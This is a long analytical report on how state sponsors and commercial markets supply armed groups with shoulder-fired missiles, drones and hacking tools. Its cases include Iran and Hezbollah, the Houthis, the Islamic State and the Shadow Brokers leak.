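Looted depots sometimes yield better weapons. In May 2023 the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group at war with the army, displayed four launch tubes for FN-6s in the presidential palace in Khartoum. Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, was rumoured to have supplied them, but Schroeder thinks the paramilitaries probably took them from the Sudanese army's stocks.

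### Mombasa, 2002

In November 2002, al-Qaeda operatives fired two Strela-2 missiles at an Israeli airliner as it took off from Mombasa, Kenya. Both missed, and RANE thinks countermeasures on the aircraft probably saved it. United Nations investigators later concluded that the missiles had come from Yemen through Somalia.

This attack illustrates the retransfer problem. The state that made the missiles was not arming al-Qaeda, and the attackers needed no sponsor, only a region where such weapons had been changing hands for years. A government that assesses one recipient before supplying a missile also accepts the risk that a later owner will misuse it, and it will never have heard of most of them.

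OCCRP's *A Disturbing Market in Illegal Surface to Air Missiles Grows Worldwide* calls the near miss a "wake-up call". States disposed of tens of thousands of surplus missiles and improved security at depots that held thousands more. More than 100 countries adopted or endorsed export guidelines, including those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, that in effect ban transfers to armed groups. Zeigler and colleagues found no MANPADS attack on a civilian aircraft between 2007 and the end of their data in 2018. (The missile that destroyed a Malaysia Airlines flight over Ukraine in 2014 was a much larger, vehicle-mounted type.) The new rules and the end of the war in Angola, where a third of all the attacks had taken place, may both have helped prevent attacks.

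### How many groups hold them

No one has a reliable count of the missiles that armed groups hold. Researchers count groups instead, and their totals measure different things. In *Armed groups' holdings of guided light weapons*, Rigual (2013) counted 59 groups that had possessed guided light weapons since 1998. About a year later, the Small Arms Survey counted at least 84. Both totals include groups that had only anti-tank missiles.

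For MANPADS alone, Zeigler and colleagues list 57 groups, drawing on defence databases, government material and earlier surveys. They confirm that 31 had the missiles and only suspect that the other 26 did. The list includes movements that no longer exist, such as the Khmer Rouge, so it is closer to a historical record than a count of current holders.

They also infer from the history of attacks that most groups obtain MANPADS from foreign patrons, but their table of groups only partly supports this. By their coding, 28 of the 57 groups receive weapons from a state, and 21 receive no state support. Of the 31 groups confirmed to hold MANPADS, 18 receive weapons from a state, though that state may have supplied rifles and rockets but not the missiles. Sponsorship looks like the most common single route, but a large minority of holders seem to have obtained the missiles without it.

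Schroeder counts only reports that include a photograph or video of the weapon, and he discards any whose image seems false or manipulated. This leaves 237 reports of possession, transfer or use by unauthorised holders between January 2015 and August 2023. They come from 13 of the 26 states and territories he studied and show at least 12 models. Nearly half the cases show incomplete systems. The method guards well against rumour, but it favours groups that display their weapons publicly and will miss a group that keeps its missiles out of sight.

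Schroeder also separates the missiles by quality. Old Strela-2s appear in all 13 states, and their origins are often impossible to establish after decades of exports and resale. Advanced missiles appear in nine, and he names foreign governments as their primary source. Iran has supplied them across more of the region than any other government. An armed group can get a 40-year-old missile in several ways, but to get a modern one it usually needs a sponsor or a badly guarded depot that happens to contain some.

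*Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Iran, a sponsor of armed groups, had agreed to buy 300 to 400 Chinese MANPADS for $60 million to $70 million through a Hong Kong company. China's foreign ministry called the reports groundless. In August, Israel National News' *Iran reportedly receives 300 anti-aircraft missiles* (2026) repeated an Arabic-language claim that about 300 had arrived from Russia and China, but this is thin evidence. Neither report mentions any missiles being passed to a militia. Iran wants them for its own defence during a war with the United States and Israel, and a government that is short of missiles has less reason to give them away. If the war ends and Iran still has the missiles, its record of supplying armed groups will become more relevant. Armed groups have meanwhile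 been acquiring heavier air defences. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces ordered a vehicle-mounted Chinese system and 25 missiles for it from an unknown supplier in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Non-state groups get new arms from states* (2026).

### How the theory fared

Sponsors have mostly supplied newer MANPADS, although the delegation theory suggests that they prefer to give away older weapons. The Stingers that went to Afghanistan were newly made, Qaddafi's Strela-2s were a recent design, and Hezbollah has displayed launcher grips with markings from 2016 and 2017. This is probably because an old missile does little against an air force that carries flares, so a sponsor that wants results has to send something better. The theory's prediction depends on older models working nearly as well as newer ones, as they do with rifles.

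The record better supports the prediction that sponsors that fear exposure will choose weapons that are hard to trace. The CIA began by supplying Soviet-designed missiles, Qatar reportedly bought Chinese missiles through Sudan, and Iran has supplied Chinese-designed missiles and copies of Soviet ones. The United States dropped this precaution in 1986, when its role was already an open secret.

Iran's Palestinian clients provide a sharper test, because under the theory Iran should trust Islamic Jihad with more than it trusts Hamas with. Islamic Jihad's military wing is the only Palestinian force that Schroeder found with complete advanced MANPADS. It showed at least four in May 2023. Hamas, a much larger organisation, had displayed only advanced launcher grips, which it had attached to old Strela-2 tubes. This fits the theory, but Islamic Jihad's missiles are a Soviet design that Schroeder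 does not trace to Iran, and Hamas may keep its best weapons hidden.

The American refusal in Syria is the strongest support for the claim that sponsors hold back the weapons that would hurt them most if diverted. There is much less support for the hope that a sponsor can withdraw a weapon later. A sponsor can stop sending missiles but cannot disable those it has already sent, which is why the CIA had to offer its former clients money to return theirs.

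Governments have still controlled MANPADS better than many other weapons, partly because they can count them. Each missile has a serial number, so an inspector can tell when one is missing from a depot. The same check would not reveal the theft of a computer file, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Old missiles stay usable longer than officials once hoped. Published estimates of the Strela-2's shelf life range from 10 to 22 years, but a specialist who examined Peruvian missiles from 1971 found them fully functional after 48 years of basic storage. Groups in Gaza and Iraq have launched Strela-2s since 2020, most with improvised batteries. Heat, damp and rough handling ruin many missiles, but some in a lost stockpile may still work after half a century.

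The remaining source of missiles is new production. Because few states make MANPADS, a few dozen governments were able to agree on export rules that cover nearly the whole supply. Western producers appear to have followed those rules. Iran and North Korea now make their own missiles and have supplied them to armed groups or to governments under embargo. Both are already under heavy sanctions, so other states have little left to threaten them with.

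## Drones: supplied by sponsors, bought in shops and built locally

Armed groups do not make their own shoulder-fired missiles, but several make their own drones and many more buy them. This makes it possible to compare groups that had a state's help with groups that had only money and an internet connection, which was not possible with missiles.

The word "drone" covers two different machines. A quadcopter, the kind photographers use, hovers on four rotors and can film a trench or drop a small bomb into it, usually within a few kilometres of its pilot. A one-way attack drone resembles a small aeroplane with a warhead, and it flies to a target tens or hundreds of kilometres away and explodes there. Shops sell quadcopters, while most of the one-way attack drones in this section follow Iranian designs.

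### Three aircraft for Hezbollah

In November 2004 Hezbollah flew a drone into Israeli airspace on a short surveillance mission. *Beyond the Axis*, a study by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, based on more than 250 interviews, describes Hezbollah as the first non-state group known to have used a drone for military purposes. The following spring, a Lebanese businessman told American diplomats that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had given the group three Ababil-T drones. One crashed after its first flight and another developed a mechanical fault, which left one in working order. Nobody in Hezbollah knew how to repair the fault, so the group needed an Iranian technician.

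By about 2006 Hezbollah was using armed drones against Israel. By 2014 it had its own drone base at Baalbek, in eastern Lebanon, and in September of that year it was carrying out drone strikes in Syria. It was estimated to have more than 2,000 drones in the early 2020s, many of them built in Lebanon.

Iran moved from supplying weapons to teaching people how to build them because its deliveries kept failing. Hezbollah needed to rearm after its 2006 war with Israel, but Western and Israeli forces were intercepting shipments at sea. Israel was also blockading Gaza, where Hamas had taken power. Iran responded with courses lasting several months for Hamas engineers who had studied physics or chemistry. They went home with blueprints and knew how to find parts through ordinary trade. A similar change had already happened in Iraq with armour-piercing roadside bombs. An American official said in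 2008 that most of them were by then made locally.

### From whole aircraft to parts in Yemen

When the Houthis captured Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to the Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. They had worked with Hezbollah advisers since about 2006. Capturing the city gave them the national army's missiles and many of the people who knew how to fire them.

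The Houthis' first attack drone was the Qasef-1, which they said they had built themselves. *Houthi rebels flying Iranian-made 'Kamikaze drones' into surveillance radars* (Diamond, 2017) reports that Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, concluded that they had not, because the drone was nearly identical to Iran's Ababil and its serial numbers began with the same prefixes. Six of the drones had come through Oman, on a known smuggling route from Iran. The Houthis were crashing Qasef-1s into the radars of Patriot air-defence batteries so that their missiles could get through.

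Within a few years the claim of local manufacture was partly true. Levant News' *Yemen's Houthis making more lethal drones with Iranian components* reports that the same investigators later found that the Houthis had moved on to longer-range drones with explosive warheads and appeared to have begun making some parts in 2018. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which monitors the arms embargo, dated the change similarly. According to EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026), the panel found that Houthi weapons from 2015 and 2016 had often arrived complete or partly built, whereas by 2018 the imports were more often valuable parts for local assembly.

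Seizures also suggest a shift to local assembly. In 2015, the first year of the war, complete Iranian weapons made up 37.5% of the items that navies and border forces intercepted on their way to the Houthis. By 2024 the share had fallen below 14%, and most of the seized items were engines, guidance electronics, composite materials, detonators and chemicals. These percentages count items, not their value or usefulness, and they depend on where inspectors look. A customs officer opening containers in Aden will find more electronics than a warship stopping smugglers' boats. Many shipments can also go undetected. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but patrols have captured only five motors for them, all in one shipment. For drones, however, the seizures match the findings of two separate teams of investigators, so the shift to local assembly is probably real.

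Many of the parts in Houthi drones are now available to anyone. The Century Foundation estimates from interception records that 60% of the components and materials in the Qasef-2K, a later version of the Qasef-1, come from China and about 15% from Iran. Khabar News Agency's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), an Arabic account of the UN panel's latest report, lists electric motors, batteries, satellite-navigation receivers and flight controllers of a kind that civilian drones also use.

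Iran was still sending complete drones in 2025. A large seizure that year contained a whole Shahed-107 attack drone and dozens of piston engines, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. FDD accepts that the Houthis build drones from commercial parts but argues that key elements of their supply still depend on Tehran. The UN panel's 2024 report cited testimony that the Houthis could not develop and produce complex weapons without foreign support. Both judgements cover missiles as well as drones, and missiles require more outside help. The Jerusalem Post reports that Conflict Armament Research examined missile parts from a June 2025 seizure and found codes showing which system each part belonged to, so someone outside Yemen had in effect packed them as kits.

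Local building has gone together with a remarkable increase in range. The Ababil type can reach targets about 200 kilometres away. Drones of the Sammad series, also an Iranian design, have reached targets up to 2,600 kilometres from Yemen, which puts the whole of Israel within range. By October 2023 the Houthis had carried out more than 350 drone attacks on their local and regional rivals. (They also claimed the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, though who launched it is a separate question.)

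### Why Iraqi militias still receive finished drones

Iran has helped its closest client militias in Iraq for longer than it has helped the Houthis, but they don't seem to build their own long-range drones. The Century Foundation suggests this is because Iran can easily smuggle finished weapons across the border and treats Kata'eb Hezbollah, the leading one of these militias, almost as a wing of its own Revolutionary Guards. The militias have launched hundreds of drone strikes on Israeli and Gulf targets since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, mostly with the Shahed-101, a newer type with a longer range than the Ababil-T.

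This is close to the paired comparison needed to test the theory of sponsorship, since it involves one sponsor and two clients with similar drones. Under that theory, Iran should want to keep its clients dependent on its supplies so that it can punish disloyalty. It has done so in Iraq, but in Yemen and Gaza it gave up much of that control by teaching its clients to build their own drones. Geography may explain most of the difference. Iran seems to prefer dependent clients but to accept more independent ones when the alternative is a client with no weapons.

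The prediction that sponsors give their most sensitive help to their most dependent clients fits the evidence less well. Iran recruited Afghan Shia fighters into a force called the Fatemiyoun and sent them to dangerous fronts in Syria. The fighters had no power base at home and no other patron, so few groups depended on Iran more. They trained at the same Syrian sites as Hezbollah and Houthi fighters, but Iran gave them no instruction in advanced weapons and no path to making any. The Houthis, who had territory, tax revenue and ports, got far more help. A group that depends on its sponsor but lacks competence seems to get very little sensitive help. Political loyalty does matter, since only the Iraqi militias closest to Tehran received the longer-range drones.

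### Drones from a shop

The Islamic State, the jihadist movement that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had no sponsor and bought its drones. In August 2014 it released footage, filmed with a commercial quadcopter, of a Syrian air base that it was about to attack. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how the group bought drones and parts through a network of companies and buyers in several countries, then adapted them. In October 2016 one of its drones exploded while Kurdish soldiers were examining it and killed two of them. By January 2017 the group was publishing video of quadcopters dropping small bombs on vehicles and soldiers with fair accuracy.

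The drones worked well for a short time. General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations forces, said in 2017 that 70 drones had been in the air over one 24-hour period during the battle for Mosul, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. The attacks declined later that year as the group lost territory and its opponents brought in jammers.

Mexican cartels are not armed groups in the strict sense, but they are a useful test of what the market alone can supply, because no state equipped them. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that the cartels' recorded drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Better recording may account for part of this rise, but its size is hard to explain unless many people learned to use armed drones quickly and without foreign instructors.

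### A higher ceiling and a wider spread

The table compares the four cases. The last column uses different measures because nobody has counted all four groups in the same way.

| Group | Main source | First recorded use | Longest reach | Payload | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Iran, then local building | 2004, surveillance | About 200 km with the Ababil type, more with the Shahed-101 | Warhead of tens of kilograms | About 1,500 drone attacks in the 2023–25 war |
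| Houthis | Iran, then local building | 2016, attacks on radars | Up to 2,600 km | 30 kg advertised for the Qasef-1 | More than 350 drone attacks by October 2023 |
| Islamic State | Commercial market | 2014, filming | A few kilometres | Bombs about the size of a grenade | Up to 70 flights in a day |
| Mexican cartels | Commercial market | Counted from 2020 | A few kilometres | About 16 kg on a $5,000 model | 233 attacks in 2022 |

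The largest difference is in range. The Houthis' drones can fly several hundred times as far as those of the groups that bought theirs in shops. The gap in payload is much smaller and has been closing. The $5,000 drone that cartels use for smuggling can lift about half the weight of the Qasef-1's advertised warhead, though only over a short distance.

Hezbollah, which had a sponsor, and the Islamic State, which did not, each took about two years to go from a first flight to an armed drone. But Hezbollah started a decade earlier, when no shop sold a cheap drone with a stabilised camera. Its sponsor could supply the capability before the market did. Once shops sold such drones, a group without a sponsor could start as soon as it could pay for one.

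The market has also supplied more groups than sponsors have. Iran has given one-way attack drones to Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and a few Iraqi militias. In a survey of armed groups by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 12% used drones or other aerial weapons. If that share holds for all of the roughly 380 groups the ICRC knows of, about 45 have such weapons, and most of them can't have got them from Iran.

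The record fits the idea that sponsorship gave groups more capable drones, while the market supplied drones to more groups. It is harder to say whether sponsorship caused the difference in capability, because sponsors choose whom to back. Iran invested heavily in the Houthis only after they had taken their home province in 2011 and the capital in 2014, and a group able to capture a capital might have acquired long-range drones anyway. Cartels have little use for a drone that flies 2,000 kilometres, so the short range of their drones partly reflects what they want.

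The Islamic State is the best check on these doubts. Like the Houthis, it governed millions of people, looted a national army's depots, had money, engineers and weapons workshops, and wanted to hit distant enemies. It lost Mosul in July 2017, about three years after capturing it. Neither movement could build a long-range drone alone at that stage, but three years after capturing Sana'a the Houthis were flying one that Iran had designed and probably supplied. Its range was something like 200 kilometres, compared with a few for the Islamic State's drones, and Iran's help is the most obvious reason for the difference. This is only one pair of cases, and far more aircraft were bombing the Islamic State, which must have made its engineers' work harder.

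A sponsor's help isn't enough, as the Fatemiyoun found, and it may matter less in future. Iranian buyers once had to disguise an order for about sixty German drone engines as jet-ski parts, and the German authorities caught them in 2009. Chinese firms now sell copies of the same engine. The Century Foundation says that private buyers can now order most parts of an armed drone online and learn from video tutorials how to assemble them. It still thinks that Iran's long cultivation of its clients produces organisations with their own engineers, buyers and smugglers, which money doesn't. No group without a sponsor appears to have hit a target a thousand kilometres away, though the parts have been on sale for years. That supports the Century Foundation's view for now, but a single such strike by an unsponsored group would be strong evidence against it.

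### Teachers and pilots

Drones and the tacit knowledge needed to maintain them can reach an armed group separately. In 2004 Hezbollah had three drones but nobody who could repair them, while twenty years later the Houthis could maintain their own.

The Century Foundation collected about 40 reports of drone training for Iran's allies between 2010 and 2024. In 2010, all the recorded training took place in Iran under Iranian instructors. From 2015, half of it took place elsewhere, and Hezbollah ran or helped run courses for other groups. By 2024, Hezbollah was teaching Russian soldiers in Syria to use Iranian attack drones. Forty reports are too few to give exact proportions, and secret courses will be missing from them, but it is clear enough that Iran's clients came to teach others a skill that at first only Iran could teach.

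Armed groups need outside instruction more for long-range drones than for quadcopters. Islamic State fighters and cartel members learned to drop bombs from quadcopters mostly by trial and error. Papers a researcher collected in Mosul include checklists that Islamic State drone teams filled in for their flights, so the group was evidently tracking what worked. Quadcopters are cheap to replace, and the pilot sees at once whether the bomb hit. Builders of long-range drones get much slower feedback, because they can learn almost nothing about why a drone crashed 800 kilometres away. Iran can pass on lessons from several wars, which may be the hardest part of its help to replace.

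In late 2024 another sponsor, Ukraine, reportedly sent both drones and operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive against President Assad of Syria. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that December that Ukrainian intelligence had sent the group about 150 first-person-view drones, which the pilot steers through a live video link, and about 20 experienced operators. They had arrived some weeks before Assad fell. Ukraine apparently wanted to hurt Russia, Assad's protector.

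Ignatius's Western intelligence sources judged that the help played only a modest part in the victory. This is plausible, because HTS already had its own drone unit, Assad's army collapsed within days, and 150 such drones are less than a day's supply on the Ukrainian front. HTS could have bought or built comparable drones, but not the pilots' two years of experience flying them against Russian jamming. Because the pilots and drones arrived together and the war ended so quickly, nobody can say how much that experience would have added in a longer campaign.

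### From one group to another

In July 2026 drones attacked Saudi oil facilities over two days. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed militias in Iraq and bombed them. Abdul-Zahra reports that two Saudi officials and a senior Iraqi security official told the Associated Press in September that the Houthis had helped the militias plan and carry out the attack, and that Houthi emissaries had worked in the militias' operations room.

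All of these officials spoke anonymously, and the Saudis had an interest in justifying air strikes on a neighbour's territory. Two officials of the Popular Mobilization Forces, the umbrella organisation to which the militias belong, denied taking part and denied that Houthis operated under its auspices. But a Houthi official and an Iraqi militia member both confirmed that the joint strikes had killed a Houthi official in Iraq, and neither side gained anything by admitting it. Houthis were therefore probably there, though their contribution is less certain, because the strikes also killed six Iranian advisers who could have provided the same expertise. The Iraqi militias already had drones and knew how to launch them, so if the Houthis added anything, it was probably their roughly ten years of experience attacking Saudi air defences.

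The Houthis also appear to be training groups outside Iran's usual circle. In September 2024 security services in southern Yemen detained a Somali member of al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia. He confessed to arranging travel for fighters going to the Houthis for training in basic tactics, improvised bombs and drones. A confession in custody is weak evidence by itself, but this one matches rumours that several intelligence services had already heard. The two movements belong to rival branches of Islam, so shared religious beliefs can't explain the cooperation.

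The case of Sudan is more speculative. In July 2025 its state arms manufacturer unveiled a drone, the Safaroog, that looks almost exactly like the Ababil-T. The Century Foundation suspects the Houthis helped, since they know how to build the Ababil-T and allegedly have trainers in Sudan. But Iran had an earlier agreement for Sudan to make a different Iranian drone and could have passed on this design itself, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whether the help came from the Houthis or Iran.

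A group that passes on a missile has one fewer for itself, which limits how many it can give away, but it can teach skills without losing them. Iran probably approves of most of this teaching and may have arranged some of it, but its approval matters less now than it did when every course took place in Iran.

### The arsenals in late 2026

In September 2026 the Houthis advanced rapidly and took control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, according to the Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026). They were also striking Saudi oil facilities. *The Paradox of Yemen’s War* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Deccan Chronicle, notes that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Britain and Israel had all bombed the Houthis over the previous decade, and that the group had grown stronger each time.

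By November, coalition strikes had destroyed Houthi missile launchers, weapons factories and stores, making it harder for the group to keep up its attacks. Gornall (2026) nonetheless says in *How much firepower do Yemen's Houthis still possess?* that the group has a large stock of drones and missiles that can reach targets across Saudi Arabia, and that AI, Iranian technology and local manufacturing are helping it develop better weapons. In an October assessment, Conflict Armament Research identified seven components of an Iranian type of medium-range ballistic missile in cargo seized at Aden, with papers that named a Chinese supplier. The investigators took the parts as a sign that the Houthis were trying to produce such missiles themselves, which would be much harder than assembling drones. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and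 missile* that the Council agreed in mid-November, by a unanimous vote, on measures to halt Houthi drone and missile production.

Hezbollah's position is harder to judge. Israel said it had destroyed more than two-thirds of the group's rockets and drones in 2023 and 2024, and killed its leader and many of its commanders. The fall of Assad in December 2024 then cut its main supply route from Iran. Abdul-Zahra writes that Hezbollah has suffered major losses and that the Houthis and Iraqi militias have taken over much of its role. The Century Foundation stresses how fast it rearmed and how much better than expected it fought against Israel in 2026. Both accounts can be true if Hezbollah lost most of its weapons and many of its commanders but kept some of its engineers and buyers.

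One of those buyers, Fadel Zehri, worked from Barcelona. Zehri, a Lebanese man from a family loyal to Hezbollah, used the identities of a travel agency's customers to place many small orders for drone engines and parts with European and Asian suppliers. Israeli investigators found one of the engines in the wreckage of a drone that hit a retirement home in Herzliya in October 2024, and traced it back with European police. Spanish and German investigators believe he bought enough to build 1,500 to 2,000 drones, close to the size of Hezbollah's whole attack fleet before the war.

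## Cyber tools: why states rarely share code that then spreads anyway

There is hardly any public evidence that state sponsors give their clients hacking tools more freely than missiles or drones, even though software costs almost nothing to copy. By contrast, Fadel Zehri had to find another engine for every drone Hezbollah wanted to build. The most damaging hacking tools known to have escaped from a government were leaked, and other governments and criminals became their main users.

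### What a hacker needs besides code

Hackers usually break into a computer through a flaw in its software. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to get in. Once inside, the attackers need other programs, usually called tools, to search the network and to copy or destroy files. They also need infrastructure, such as servers for sending commands, and people who can choose a target and improvise when something goes wrong. Smeets (2022) adds organisation and abbreviates the five to PETIO (people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation).

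An exploit is most valuable while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw it uses. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, and the exploit stops working on every computer whose owner installs it. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) argues that organised reporting of flaws limits how long attackers can use them.

### Why lending an exploit can ruin it

Smeets argues that each use of an exploit or tool may reveal it to the victim, who can then fix the flaw and warn others. Sharing one therefore puts the owner's copy at risk, whereas selling fighter jets to an ally doesn't make the seller's remaining jets less effective. The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons* describes such tools with the economists' term "rivalrous", meaning that one user's consumption leaves less for everyone else. Discovery is more likely if the attack does visible damage, hits many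 targets or hits a technically skilled victim, so an owner who wants an exploit to last will use it quietly against a few valuable targets. An armed group that wants to frighten or embarrass its enemy is likely to seek visible damage, which makes sharing an exploit with it especially risky.

Shared code also confuses investigators, who may blame the state that supplied it for the recipient's attacks. Most states would fear this, though some might welcome the ambiguity.

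Smeets therefore expects states to share expertise, infrastructure and organisational help, none of which makes the giver's arsenal less effective. He also expects them to share spying tools more readily than destructive ones, which attract more attention. NATO fits this pattern. Its members train together, but in an operation a member offers to produce an effect, such as disabling a network, without telling its allies how it will do so.

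The inequality used earlier for a sponsor's decision needs one more term to cover this:

$$B > pR + qL + uV$$

Here $u$ is the chance that the group's use of the code exposes it, and $V$ is what the code would still have been worth to the sponsor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain $B$ is 3 and the expected harm from retaliation and diversion together is 1.1. The sponsor would share a missile on those terms, but it would withhold an exploit with a remaining value of 8 once the chance of exposure exceeds about 24%. Sharing the exploit can therefore leave the sponsor worse off even if the group is entirely loyal and the sponsor stays hidden, whereas providing a training course doesn't risk this loss.

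Smeets was writing about transfers between states. His reasoning should apply even more strongly to armed groups, which states trust less than they trust allies, but the evidence is weak. NATO members may conceal their methods simply because intelligence agencies conceal most things, and a successful secret transfer would leave no public record. A well-known exception between close partners is Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010. It was reportedly a joint American and Israeli project, though neither government has confirmed this.

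The argument is weakest for old exploits. Once a flaw has a patch, an exploit for it is of little use to a sophisticated intelligence service but still works against victims who haven't installed the patch, so a sponsor could lose almost nothing by sharing it. By then, however, the client can often find a version online, so the sponsor's help adds little.

### Hackers who already had the skills

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) is the standard account of how states work with outside hackers. Maurer counts any intermediary as a proxy if a state knowingly enables its offensive operations, even passively. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) summarises his three kinds of relationship between states and proxies.

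Under delegation, which Maurer illustrates with American contractors, the state keeps effective control. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, describes how the government screens these contractors, watches their work and can punish them, and the Carnegie Endowment (2018) mentions a $460 million award to six companies for work that included help with offensive operations. Under orchestration, the state gives money or logistical help to hackers who share its aims but controls them less tightly, as Iran and Syria have done. Under sanctioning, Maurer's third category, the state ignores hackers who attack foreigners from its territory. This is common in the former Soviet Union and is toleration rather than sponsorship in the narrower sense.

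Missiles and drones passed from states to armed groups, as from Iran to Hezbollah, but in Maurer's cases capability often flows from the group to the state. Mannan notes that many non-state hackers had these skills before governments did, and that governments turn to them partly because they cannot recruit enough talent. From 2012 Iran coordinated and paid students who had previously hacked on their own. Many states were still developing these skills in the 2010s. Maurer told Young (2018), in *Loaded Computers*, that about half a dozen countries counted as cyber powers around 2010, and that by 2018 more than 30 wanted to become one.

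The proxies Maurer studies are mostly contractors, students and criminals, and few belong to an organisation that also fights with guns. His book is therefore better evidence about why states hire hackers than about whether they equip militias. But he also argues that states should control their proxies tightly to prevent escalation and the spread of capabilities.

### Lebanon

The best-documented case that comes close to sponsorship involves a group of hackers in Lebanon. Microsoft's *Exposing POLONIUM activity and infrastructure targeting Israeli organizations* (2022) reports that the group, which it calls POLONIUM, targeted or broke into more than 20 Israeli organisations in about three months. Many were manufacturers, technology firms or defence suppliers. In one case the hackers broke into a service provider and used that access to target a law firm and an aviation company.

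Microsoft had high confidence that POLONIUM operated from Lebanon, but only moderate confidence that it coordinated with hackers tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. A group that US Cyber Command places inside the ministry had earlier attacked several of POLONIUM's victims, and POLONIUM used some of the same cloud services and the same commercial VPN as Iranian groups. This overlap is only suggestive, because anyone can subscribe to those services and many spies would target an Israeli defence supplier. Microsoft did not say that POLONIUM belonged to Hezbollah.

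Microsoft also suggested, only as a hypothesis, a "hand-off" in which the ministry breaks into a network and then lets POLONIUM in. If this happened, the ministry would be sponsoring the group by giving it access to particular victims while keeping its own methods secret. Iran loses very little by sharing access to a network that its spies have finished with.

POLONIUM probably didn't need secret exploits either. About 80% of the victims Microsoft observed ran equipment from one manufacturer, so Microsoft thought the hackers had likely used a flaw known since at least 2019. The group had custom tools, but Microsoft did not attribute them to Iran. MITRE's *POLONIUM* (2022), a catalogue entry last revised in July 2026, still repeats the 2022 assessment.

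The evidence for Iranian help to Hezbollah's own hackers is weaker or comes from Hezbollah's enemies. In 2015 the Israeli security company Check Point exposed a spying campaign it called Volatile Cedar. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Check Point did not name an organisation but that other experts suspected Hezbollah. Investigators also found an Iranian hacker's alias in code on a victim's server. This is weak evidence of Iranian involvement, since hackers often reuse one another's programs and leave the original author's name in them.

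Israel later made a much more definite claim, after hackers attacked Ziv hospital in the northern city of Safed in November 2023. Israel's National Cyber Directorate, in a statement quoted by Israel Hayom (2023), blamed Agrius, a group within the Iranian intelligence ministry, working with a Hezbollah unit called Lebanese Cedar, whose commander it named. The attackers failed to disrupt the hospital, but Calcalist's *Iran and Hezbollah were behind cyberattack on Israeli hospital* reports that they stole 300,000 patient records. The directorate presented its finding as fact, after a joint investigation with the army and the domestic security service. The claim is plausible, but all three bodies belong to a state that was fighting Hezbollah at the time, so it needs independent support. Even if it is right, it describes a joint operation, and Iran may not have given Hezbollah any code to keep.

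Iranian state hackers also pose as independent groups. According to JISS, an Israeli think tank, the state group Agrius, which Microsoft calls Pink Sandstorm, attacked an Israeli company under the name Black Shadow.

### Gaza

Hamas is the clearest example of an armed group that built its own hacking capability. *The cyber strategy and operations of Hamas* (Handler, 2022) traces its progress over about a decade. In a campaign that began in 2013, Hamas sent many Israelis crude emails that promised pornography but contained spyware. By 2018 it had put a working World Cup app in Google's official store. The app downloaded spyware after installation, and within weeks the group had collected information about Israeli bases and armoured vehicles from soldiers' phones. By 2022 Hamas was using previously unknown spyware that was better at avoiding detection.

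The victims installed the software themselves, so the attackers did not need a rare exploit. Handler documents Iranian help with rockets and drones but does not establish how far that help extended to hacking, so confidence that Iran gave Hamas hacking tools should be low.

Iran's behaviour after the attack of 7 October 2023 also suggests that states rarely share cyber tools. Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* reports that Iran used its own people to carry out hacking and propaganda in support of Hamas, and that its first efforts were improvised. *Tool of First Resort* (Joyce and Huntley, 2024) found no sign that Hamas had used cyber operations to support the attack itself. States have less reason to share hacking tools than drones, because they can hack an enemy from their own territory, while a drone with a range of 200 kilometres has to be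 launched near its target.

### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 a still-unidentified party calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first batch included exploits for firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. Eight months later it released a more dangerous set, including EternalBlue, an exploit for the file-sharing system in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

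| Date | Event | Days from the release of EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | First tools published | 244 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the Windows flaw | 31 before |
| 14 April 2017 | EternalBlue published | 0 |
| 2 May 2017 | Criminals are using it to mine cryptocurrency | 18 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 28 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 74 after |

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher triggered an off switch in its code. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The British government put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In a criminal complaint, American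 prosecutors accused the programmer Park Jin Hyok of involvement in both WannaCry and the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Mannan describes Park's employer as a front company for the North Korean government that also served ordinary customers.

NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, then spread worldwide using stolen passwords and two leaked exploits, one of them EternalBlue. The passwords let it infect even computers that had been patched against the exploits. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia's military. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion, including up to $300 million for the Danish shipping company Maersk. The total is rough because many victims never published their losses.

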